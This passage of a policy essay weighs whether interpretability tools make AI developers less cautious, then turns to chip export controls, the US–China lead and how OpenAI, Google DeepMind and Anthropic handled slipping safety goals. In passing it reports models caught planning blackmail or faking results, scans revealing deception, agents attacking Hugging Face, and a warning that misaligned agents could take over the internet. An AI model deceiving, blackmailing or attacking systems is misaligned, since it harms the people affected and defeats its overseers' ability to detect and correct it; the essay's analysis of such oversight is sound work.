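Climate researchers have tested a similar worry for about a decade. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and carbon removal would take carbon dioxide out of the air. Nobody has used either on a scale that would stop global warming, so people who change their behaviour because of them are responding largely to a promise, as AI developers would be with an MRI for AI.

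Experiments on the public have found little sign that the prospect of solar geoengineering makes people less cautious. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave more than 650 people the chance to spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who first learned about a plan to cool the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere offset more than the others did. The data suggested that the plan had alarmed them.

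Carbon removal may be more reassuring. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) surveyed 984 American adults for *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, and had some of them read about carbon removal in general or about a particular method. Climate change seemed less threatening to people who read about carbon removal in general, about machines that capture carbon from the air, or about burning plants for energy and storing the carbon. This reduced their support for cutting emissions. Reading about reforestation did not have this effect. In some cases, the information also increased support in other ways, which partly offset the reduction.

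Fear of risk compensation can also do harm. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), groups of players tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to ordinary efforts. The others kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, so they avoided a technology that would have made everyone better off.

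The evidence that promises have delayed climate action is mostly historical. McLaren and Markusson (2020), in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, divide the history of climate targets since the 1980s into five phases, accompanied by new technological promises from nuclear power to carbon removal. They argue that these promises let governments put off cutting emissions while appearing to have a plan. But the historical record cannot show what governments would have done without the promises, and some might have delayed just as long with a different excuse.

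*Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques* (McLaren, 2020) estimates that countries might count on removing 50 to 229 billion tonnes of carbon instead of cutting emissions, and then fail to remove it. If side effects are included, along with emissions that countries don't cut because they imagine later removal will make up for them, the total could reach 1.4°C of warming. These figures are preliminary and describe a possible outcome rather than an observed one.

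The experiments apply poorly to AI because their participants did not control a major source of emissions or stand to profit from one. A few AI companies control the pace of frontier development, know far more about the promised fix than the public does, and stand to gain from going faster. Interpretability also sounds more like carbon removal than solar geoengineering, since it is meant to address the underlying problem and has few frightening side effects.

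Professional motor racing may be a closer comparison. *Notes on risk compensation* cites studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, that found especially strong evidence that drivers respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many studies of ordinary motorists found little or no effect. Going slightly faster makes a racing driver much more likely to win, and the same is true of a company trying to release the best model first. But racing drivers suffer much of the harm from a crash themselves and soon learn whether a safety device works, whereas an AI company could rely on a poor detector for years without finding out.

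The historical work suggests looking for the effect in developers' risk estimates. McLaren and Markusson found that technological promises often remained hidden in the models used to advise governments, so a plan could meet its target on paper without the emissions cuts that would otherwise have been necessary. A developer whose attitude to risk has not changed could do the same by approving a training run today because its risk estimate for the finished model assumes a scan that nobody has built.

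### The charge against interpretability research

Critics think interpretability may already have a similar effect on developers. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, warned that the research could be harmful overall. Segerie thought it could give people a false sense of control over their models, and that companies could use it for safety-washing. He also thought much of the work would help make models more capable.

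In the small model, a false sense of control means believing that *d* is 0.8 when it is 0.5. An impressive demonstration can cause this error even if nobody lies. When researchers catch a model thinking of blackmail or a faked result, readers remember the success but have no comparable picture of the cases the tool missed. Segerie wrote before the best of these demonstrations, so his warning is more relevant now if the tools still miss most flaws, and less relevant otherwise.

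The charge that interpretability research advances capabilities does not depend on whether it makes developers more confident. Researchers who know how a model performs a task may find a more efficient way to do it. The clearest early example involves induction heads, components that let a language model notice a repeated sequence and continue it. Interpretability researchers identified them in transformers, the design that most language models use. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) then used a task based on induction heads, along with other tasks, to find out why a rival design was worse at language.

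The rival design struggled to recall earlier words and to compare words across a passage. Fu, Dao and colleagues built a new component to do both. A 125-million-parameter model that combined this component with two standard transformer layers predicted text slightly better than an ordinary transformer. With a further technique, larger hybrid models generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers. Interpretability helped the researchers see what the rival design was missing, but it contributed only part of this advance.

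In the small model, such advances raise *b*, the gain from speed. Harm depends on the square of *b*, so a 10 per cent increase in *b* raises harm by 21 per cent if the developer is free to speed up. Keeping the results secret would limit this effect but also prevent other companies from using them for safety. Research that only detects flaws should help capabilities less than research that explains in detail how a model works. The field does both, however, and a developer usually has to understand a flaw to fix it.

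Critics have not shown how much interpretability has contributed to the recent acceleration in AI. A few examples are not enough to measure this, and the acceleration could have other causes. The charge that interpretability speeds up AI is also in tension with the charge that its tools are too weak to tell researchers much about a model, because such weak tools probably won't help much to improve it either. Both charges can be true only if the tools provide enough insight to improve models but not enough to make them safe. This is possible because improving a model does not require finding every flaw.

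Other kinds of safety research may already have made developers less cautious, as critics fear interpretability will. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method makes models more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. But it also makes models much more useful as products, so a company that cared only about sales might have released them just as quickly.

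### Would developers scale anyway?

In a comment on *Notes on risk compensation*, one reader replied to the critics that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint", and that AI developers did not seem to be showing much. If everyone is already going as fast as possible, better detection cannot make them go faster. The essay's writer largely agreed that this was the situation at the time, but thought there was a good chance it would change as systems became more dangerous.

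By 2026 this had begun to change at Anthropic, which held back Mythos for several months and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. These delays count against the reply, because a company that has slowed down for safety can speed up again once reassured. If a clean scan had persuaded the company to cut a planned six-week delay to two weeks, interpretability would have brought the next model forward by four weeks. Whether that was wise would depend on how much the scan had shown.

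Companies also differ in how cautious they are. A careful developer may respond to better detection by moving faster, while one that ignores safety keeps the same pace and becomes slightly safer if it adopts the tool. The most careful companies are also the most likely to invest in interpretability. Giving their tools to careless rivals could therefore do more good than using them internally, provided the tools didn't make those rivals' models more capable.

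The same commenter argued that technical safety research often helps people form a common view of how dangerous AI is. This matters because the least worried developer may otherwise be the one that presses ahead. Research that makes that developer more careful reduces risk even if risk compensation is strong. The benefit depends on publishing what the tools miss as well as what they find.

### Interpretability as a smoking gun

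Supporters can also argue that interpretability may be what makes a slowdown possible. In 2025, Amodei wrote that the lack of insight into models made it hard to find definitive evidence of large-scale risks, and so to rally support for addressing them. Researchers had not caught models "red-handed" in the real world, so the public had to judge theoretical arguments that some found compelling and others laughable. A clear internal record of a model planning to deceive its developers could provide definitive evidence.

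The small model can include this effect. Suppose a discovery correctly persuades a developer that flaws are twice as harmful as it had thought. The developer then halves its speed, which reduces total harm by three-quarters. If the same research also raises *d* from 0 to 0.5, so that the developer catches half the flaws, the two effects on speed cancel out. The developer keeps its original speed, and total harm is half what it was before the research. Better detection therefore need not increase speed if the detector also reveals that flaws are more harmful than the developer thought.

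Nanda thinks interpretability is better at demonstrating misalignment than at ruling it out, which supports this argument. If he is right, a tool could be good enough to justify a slowdown long before it could justify scaling.

There are three difficulties, though. A developer might fix the particular flaw and carry on, as companies usually do with software bugs. Rivals might say that the flaw affected only that company's model. And if a detector is announced as a way to find conclusive evidence of a flaw, people may treat it as reassurance when it finds nothing, even if it misses most flaws.

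Events in 2026 also weaken the claim that a slowdown has to wait for interpretability. The most striking evidence of danger came from how models behaved, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which investigators could establish from the agents' actions and messages. Interpretability could still show whether a model intended an action or made a mistake, and it might reveal a danger before it harmed anyone. But developers already have some compelling evidence, so they may not need a clearer view inside the models to justify slowing down.

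### Evidence that would separate these views

The competing accounts make different predictions about how a company responds to news about its tools.

| News | If outside pressure fixes speed | If detection reduces caution | If interpretability provides a smoking gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool becomes more sensitive | The schedule stays the same | The next model comes sooner or with fewer other safeguards | The schedule stays the same until the tool finds something |
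| A tool proves weaker than expected | The schedule stays the same | The company slows down or adds safeguards | The schedule stays the same, but support for a slowdown may weaken |
| A scan reveals serious deception | The company fixes the flaw and carries on | The company delays the affected model | Several companies or governments slow development |

A company that relied on a tool should become more careful when the tool fails, so bad news about a tool is an especially useful test of that reliance. Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to deprioritize sparse autoencoders may be such a case. If its leaders had been relying on autoencoders to make later models safe, they should have delayed those models or asked for other safeguards. If they did neither, then the tool had little influence on their plans or they ignored the bad news. Comparing their risk assessments from before and after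 the decision could show which.

An outside evaluator could test whether an expected fix makes a company less cautious by obtaining a sealed copy of its training schedule and planned safeguards before the company learns how well a new tool works, then comparing the copy with what the company does afterwards. Public release dates are not enough for this test, because companies change them for many reasons. The evaluator would also have to check whether the company dropped any safeguards, since it can become less careful without changing its schedule.

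Evaluators could also run an experiment like the ones in climate research, but with the people who make the decisions. They could give senior staff at several companies the same description of a model with a clean scan. They would tell half that the scan catches 50 per cent of serious flaws, and the other half that it catches 90 per cent. Each person would then choose a release date and the safeguards to require. The difference between the groups would show how much less cautious these people become when detection is better, though their choices might change once real revenue and rivals were involved.

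## Buying time by slowing rivals

A developer that fears a rival will overtake it has a reason to hurry, even when it would rather wait for better tools. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei proposed to ease that pressure by holding China back. Export controls on AI chips would create what he called a "security buffer". The proposal has four steps:

1. The United States and its allies restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which slows Chinese developers.
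2. Democracies therefore approach the most powerful AI with a lead of one or two years.
3. Their companies "spend" part of the lead by waiting, and use the time for interpretability and other safety work.
4. The tools mature during the wait, and the companies then build the most powerful systems while they are still ahead.

Amodei himself doubted the third step, writing in a footnote that he was "quite skeptical" that even companies within democratic countries could slow down to address risk. Export controls can give these companies time to slow down, but not an incentive to do so.

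### What the controls have done

China has trouble making its own AI chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the US and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Since December 2024, US rules have also banned selling China the fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that America produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of the controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites executives at leading Chinese developers who say a chip shortage is a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. The executives' statements are stronger evidence than Anthropic's own, because Anthropic benefits from restrictions on its competitors.

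Chinese developers nevertheless use far more computing power than China produces. The American advantage in available computing power is about 16 to 1, according to 80,000 Hours, which expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's total by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fell just under the limits. They get others from smugglers, but they rely mainly on renting chips in other countries. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the trained model.

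US policy then changed direction twice in a year. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January, including a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on shipments at half the quantity sold to American customers. Beijing then restricted imports to protect its own chip industry, and about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company did not explain why.

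A day earlier, the US government had issued an interim rule against renting chips to Chinese customers. Large data centres abroad that want Nvidia's chips must now certify that they do not serve such customers, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts over US* quotes the president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, as saying the rule "sets everyone back in China".

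It is too early to know how well the rule will work, but its supporters can point to an earlier case. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Controls therefore seem to slow Chinese developers where governments enforce them. But the buffer in Amodei's plan takes years to build, and a single decision by either government can change it.

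Chinese developers also keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the difference in computing power alone should put China about 13 months behind, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to copy it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data lost to distillation by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the measures hold, they could widen the US lead without further chip restrictions.

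### How large the lead is

Several published figures are easy to mistake for the United States' lead over China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about 4 months behind the best closed ones. This differs from the gap between the two countries because some American companies publish open models, and Anthropic says Chinese developers seem to be starting to keep their best models closed. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 estimate of 4 to 7 months covers only cyber tasks. Attacking software depends largely on coding, where ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States, so the lead may be larger in other fields.

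Epoch has also found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by about 7 months on average. It dates models by their public release, which probably makes the lead look too small. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. A ChinaTalk article adds two months for this, which gives a lead of about 9 months.

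In May 2026, Anthropic claimed only that American systems were "at least several months ahead". It thought a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible if the United States closed the loopholes on chips and distillation. The lead of one or two years in Amodei's plan was therefore still a goal more than a year after he proposed it.

How much of its lead a country can safely give up also depends on what it is afraid of losing. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that a country can be behind on the best models and ahead in robotics, manufacturing or military use. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China's strategy is to accept a gap of one or two years in models and make up for it by putting AI into factories, drones and weapons faster. If that strategy works, American leaders may feel unable to give up even a long lead in models.

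On the other hand, catching up is easier than leading, because a developer that has caught up with its rivals no longer has anyone to copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the worry is that China would go on to advance the frontier itself.

### Who would spend the lead

Several companies share the national lead, so none of them can use it alone. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could make models at or near the frontier. By September 2026, Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought that two of them dominated the frontier. Two companies can reach an agreement more easily than five, but they would still have to agree on how to use the lead.

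Suppose American company A is ready to build a dangerous system today. Its American rival B will be ready in two months, and the leading Chinese developer, C, in six. Researchers need 12 months to finish a scan that would make the system safe to build. The table shows how long it takes before somebody builds the system anyway, both with this six-month American lead over China and with a 24-month lead.

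| Who waits | Six-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 months | 2 months |
| A and B | 6 months | 24 months |
| A, B and C | As long as the agreement holds | As long as the agreement holds |

If the lead over C is six months, even a perfect agreement between A and B gives researchers only half of the 12 months they need, and it uses up the whole lead. Amodei wanted democracies to stay ahead, so the two companies would have to stop waiting before the six months were up. A 24-month lead would allow the full 12 months and leave a year to spare. Export controls can lengthen the lead over C, but that doesn't help if A and B cannot agree, because A's decision depends mainly on its lead over B, which is still only two months.

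The example assumes that C keeps its pace while the others wait. ChinaTalk argues that C would slow down too, because Chinese developers rely on following American ones. They distil American models, use methods that American companies have already proved, and buy the same training data months later for much less. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

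If C slowed to half speed because A and B waited, its remaining six months of progress would take 12 months, and the researchers would finish just in time. This is optimistic, since C could still learn from models A and B had already released. But the example shows that a lead can last longer than its length in months suggests. ChinaTalk also notes that each step up in capability multiplies the computing power needed, so American companies that gave up a large share of their computing power would lose less ground than one might expect. It concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate AI.

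American companies would still need their own government's help. In an essay published in September 2026, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would require government support. Two days later, Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports. Someone who wants a lead in order to win has little reason to help companies use that lead to slow down.

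### Who bears the cost

The plan creates its own moral hazard. American companies would gain time, while Chinese developers would lose chips, and data centres in Southeast Asia might lose customers. Neither group would have a say in whether the American companies used the time for safety. Those companies would also gain commercially. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

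Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects more broadly that if frontier AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, a coalition of democracies cannot govern it alone. It calls for a United Nations process on verification, and for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to play a central part in setting standards.

Supporters can reply that a delay that prevented a catastrophe would benefit people in China too. Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful, noting that only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In a US government test that used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about misuse, but they are weak evidence about which country's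 models are more likely to be misaligned.

Much of Anthropic's case concerns the Chinese government rather than the developers. The company fears that the government would use powerful AI for repression at home and military advantage abroad. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that authoritarianism is internal to a country and does not make that country a threat to others. This is a fair objection to treating the form of government as proof of hostile intent, but it does not address the worry about carelessness, since a peaceful country could also release a dangerous model.

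### Whether controls harden the rivalry

Export controls may also make it harder to reach an agreement with China later. In May 2025, the US government warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips. Bishop (2025) reports in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"; Golden Dome; Rare Earths* that China's foreign minister called this "bullying", and that its commerce ministry said anyone who helped carry out the measures might be breaking Chinese law.

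Bauschard describes a more serious danger, which is that a very large American lead could convince Chinese leaders that they had little time left to act. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. A longer lead could then increase the danger before any of the extra time had been used for safety work.

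The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws a similar lesson from a mathematical model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has two players and four variables: the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. A two-player model cannot settle what China would do, but it suggests that conclusive evidence of danger from interpretability research might slow a rival too, provided the Americans were willing to share it. The newspaper complains that Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with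 Beijing.

Anthropic takes the opposite view of how to get an agreement. It thinks productive talks are most likely when the United States has a large advantage. This view has some support, since the White House took steps in September 2026, while the controls were in force, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But each side gives up very little by agreeing to a hotline, and could give up a great deal by limiting its pace of development.

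Critics also worry that controls will push China to build a chip industry that nobody can restrict. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its largest chip programmes years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind. Yet Beijing's restrictions on the H200 suggest that it is willing to go without some computing power now to become independent later. If its chipmakers catch up, the buffer will disappear.

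### Using a lead to go faster

A company with a long lead can wait, but it can also use its advantage to get further ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes US policy as an attempt to promote American companies' pursuit of human-level AI while slowing China. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail*, an earlier argument for the lead, says that "every month of lead will matter for safety", but also that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage.

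Anthropic's own description of success has the same problem. In the better of its two scenarios for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones "and the lead is growing", which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. The scenario doesn't include a pause for companies to finish their safety research, and a lead that is still growing has not been used for one.

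Export controls may even speed up frontier development, because the chips would be sold elsewhere. 80,000 Hours notes that American companies are short of computing power and would buy most of the chips that China could not. Nvidia expects the November rule to have no effect on its overall revenue, because so many other customers are waiting.

Suppose controls lengthen a six-month lead to 12 months, but the extra chips let American companies reach a dangerous level of capability three months earlier. If the companies do not wait, researchers have three months less to develop the scan than they would have had without controls. A three-month wait makes up for that loss, so researchers gain time only if the companies wait longer than three months.

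The best reply is that a lead over China is necessary for slowing down, even if it is not sufficient. Companies and governments that are level with China will probably refuse to slow down, whereas those that are ahead can at least choose to. This is a good argument for having a lead, but it justifies scaling only if there is some assurance that companies will use the lead to wait, and export controls cannot provide that assurance.

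### Slowing down while holding China back

In September 2026, Amodei moved the slowdown from a footnote to the centre of his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies in democracies to limit the pace of progress together, with help from their governments. He argued that they could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, so he wanted to keep the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and to stop smuggling and remote access. The Indian Express reports that he also wanted stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

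The New Indian Express objects that he was asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if China slows down more than the United States does. If American developers progressed at 80 per cent of their former pace and Chinese ones at 60 per cent, the lead would still grow.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei thought these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. In the same essay, he warned that misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. Much of the extra lead could therefore come after the danger that prompted him to write.

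The last stage of Amodei's plan was coordination with China. Kumari describes several levels of agreement, from a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI to a possible limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought a broad limit on AI development would be much harder, because each side would have so much to gain by cheating. He wanted any agreement to have strong verification, or to be narrow enough that cheating would not give either side a decisive military advantage.

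Even the narrower speed limit would be hard to verify. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count the missiles covered by Cold War treaties, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

Chinese officials and state media rejected the essay. A foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. The commerce ministry said the essay was further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told the *Global Times* that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to hold China back.

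This response does not mean that Beijing dismisses the risks of AI. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, a top Chinese security official published his own, warning of the dangers of AI in the hands of hostile forces. He also called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. The main dispute seems to be over the terms of cooperation. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Amodei's reported proposals include no offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint, so it is unclear what China would gain by agreeing to slow down.

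Amodei kept to this position in November, writing that the United States should pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". According to thezvi, he also backed three bills on chip exports and argued that the United States had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. When the US government tightened its rules on overseas data centres that month, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

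### How much time is enough

The AI Futures Project thinks no achievable lead would be long enough to make the risk very small. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) said this would take many years of slowdown and the American lead was "nowhere near that long", so an international agreement was probably necessary. He did not believe that researchers were only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI helping them. Amodei had written that the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland took him to mean that a domestic slowdown might be enough, but acknowledged that Amodei did not explicitly say so.

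The group also estimated how much time Amodei's proposals would buy. One of them would legally require a wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors, up from 14 days in Anthropic's trial. The group's median estimate was that applying this to every improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. It expected Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thought this was a slight underestimate. All these figures come from a forecasting model and are very uncertain.

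They suggest that the lead is long enough for Amodei's present proposals. A country seven to nine months ahead can delay by two months and stay ahead, especially if its rivals slow down too. Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar conclusion about AI safety in general, whose costs it considers too small to decide the race. The lead is too short if safety requires years of delay. In the earlier example where danger arrives before 2028, it took a delay of nearly six years to give a mature scan an even chance of coming first, several times the lead Anthropic hopes for.

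Lifland would try for an agreement first. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refuses, the United States may have given up part of its lead for nothing. Lifland would then have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down. Amodei's 2025 plan closely resembles this fallback.

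## What developers did when safety goals slipped

A developer with a lead over its rivals does not have to use it to give safety research more time. When that research takes longer than planned, the developer has four options. It can slow down until the research catches up. It can lower the standard, for example by accepting a tool that finds some flaws instead of most. It can keep to its schedule and rely on other safeguards, such as closer monitoring. Or it can change its justification, so that a training run it first defended by promising to scan the model goes ahead because a rival would otherwise get there first.

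Any of these can be an honest response to new information. Monitoring may work better than the developer expected, or the original goal may have measured the wrong thing. But only slowing down delays the developer's work, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to find the other three convincing.

### What each version of the argument requires

The strong version of the argument is that scaling is acceptable because understanding will arrive before dangerous capability. Suppose a developer expects a reliable scan in 2030 and dangerous capability in 2032. The developer can keep scaling if the scan slips to 2031, but a slip to 2033 means it has to delay dangerous capability by more than a year or give up this argument.

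Under the weak version of the argument, missing a safety goal makes a careful company's participation less valuable, and possibly harmful. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a company made the world safer because competing added 1 point to the chance of a catastrophe while its research removed 3. If its research removed only half a point, the company would do more harm than good and should stop training frontier models. The weak version therefore doesn't support carrying on whatever happens, though people often use it to defend doing so.

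The conditional version of the argument permits scaling only while understanding keeps up, so it requires the developer to slow down when understanding falls behind. The developer may revise its standard if new evidence shows that the old one was wrong. A good test of a revision is whether the developer would have made it while comfortably meeting the old standard.

| Response | Strong version | Weak version | Conditional version |
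|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Required if danger would now come first | Required if taking part now does more harm than good | Required |
| Lower the standard | Allowed if the lower standard would still prevent a catastrophe | Allowed | Allowed only if the old standard was wrong |
| Rely on other safeguards | Needs a different argument, since this one depends on understanding | Allowed | Allowed only if the developer named them as substitutes in advance |

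A developer that changes its justification has abandoned whichever version it was using, and the new argument needs evidence of its own.

The conditional version can also require a slowdown when nobody has missed a deadline, because it depends on whether understanding keeps up with capability. If interpretability research stays on schedule but capability advances twice as fast as expected, understanding has fallen behind.

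### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It announced a team for this called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability to do much of the work. It would check its systems partly through automated interpretability, in which software searches a model's internals for problems. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

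OpenAI was fairly clear that success meant a solution with evidence that convinced the machine-learning and safety communities. It was vaguer about failure, saying only that it hoped the team's findings would help everyone plan appropriately if the team was not highly confident in its solutions. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, but it did not promise to develop it more slowly.

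Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its four-year plan. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20 per cent. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, keeping the promise would have given the team 2 per cent of it.

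The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI has not missed the deadline, but it has dissolved the team responsible for meeting it. Some of the research continued, and in June 2024 OpenAI published a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. Both departed leaders had contributed to that work. OpenAI also continued scaling, releasing GPT-4o in the same month it dissolved the team and announcing that it had begun training its next frontier model. That month it also set up a committee of board members to review its safeguards.

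OpenAI's response is therefore closest to relying on other safeguards. The company may have had good reasons to spread safety researchers across its other teams, but a review committee cannot replace unfinished research. The case provides little evidence about whether interpretability works, because Leike complained about priorities and resources, not a scientific setback. It does show that a company can set a deadline for a safety goal, and say publicly that the danger may be close, without tying its training schedule to either.

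### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its research direction for scientific reasons. In March 2025, it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after linear probes outperformed them at recognising harmful requests. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues wrote that over the year they had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, the attempt to work out a model's internal algorithms in nearly complete detail. They now chose particular safety problems and measured whether their methods helped to solve them.

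They said that progress in ambitious reverse engineering, both their own and other people's, had disappointed them. They also said that models had become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly, and that most existing tools worked poorly on this behaviour, which often involved large models, many steps and long written reasoning.

The team also thought interpretability researchers could easily fool themselves. An explanation of a feature may look convincing without helping anyone predict or change what a model does. To avoid this, the team would pick a task with a measurable result and try the simplest method first, even if that meant only asking the model questions or reading its reasoning. They would use a more complicated tool only if it worked better.

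The team set a less ambitious goal but required stronger evidence. Beating a simple probe is harder than producing a plausible explanation. The measured result is also more useful to a developer deciding whether to trust a scan, because it gives some indication of what the scan would miss.

Google had not made training conditional on full reverse engineering, and the team had set no date for achieving it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, Google DeepMind relied mainly on careful training and oversight, backed up by monitoring and limits on access. Interpretability had a supporting role. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the month the team lowered the priority of autoencoders, and Gemini 3 Pro two weeks before the December essay.

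This fits the weak version, in which interpretability is one safeguard among several and a disappointing result does not have to stop scaling. It counts against the strong version, because some of the researchers best placed to achieve nearly complete understanding had stopped aiming for it while their company went on releasing more capable models.

### The goal Anthropic retired

Anthropic's case is harder to classify because the company has not said whether it met its goal. The goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", was due on 1 October 2026 under the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap. The constitution describes the kind of entity Anthropic wants Claude to be and the principles Claude should follow.

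The goal had three main parts. Anthropic would keep the public constitution up to date. It would check a representative sample of its later-stage training data, and the rewards used in training, for serious conflicts with the constitution. It would also run alignment assessments in which interpretability added "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", though it had only moderate confidence in this part.

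Anthropic revised the goal on 10 July, less than three months before it was due. The revision only clarified when the company had to update the public constitution, and it left the interpretability test unchanged. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, after the deadline had passed.

It gave a fairly full account of the other parts. The constitution was public and current. The check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a later check on another sample also found nothing. This is a reasonable case for relying on other safeguards, because the company tried the new check and compared it with the old ones. Such a check may still be worth keeping if it takes little effort, since training data changes, but Anthropic did explain why it stopped.

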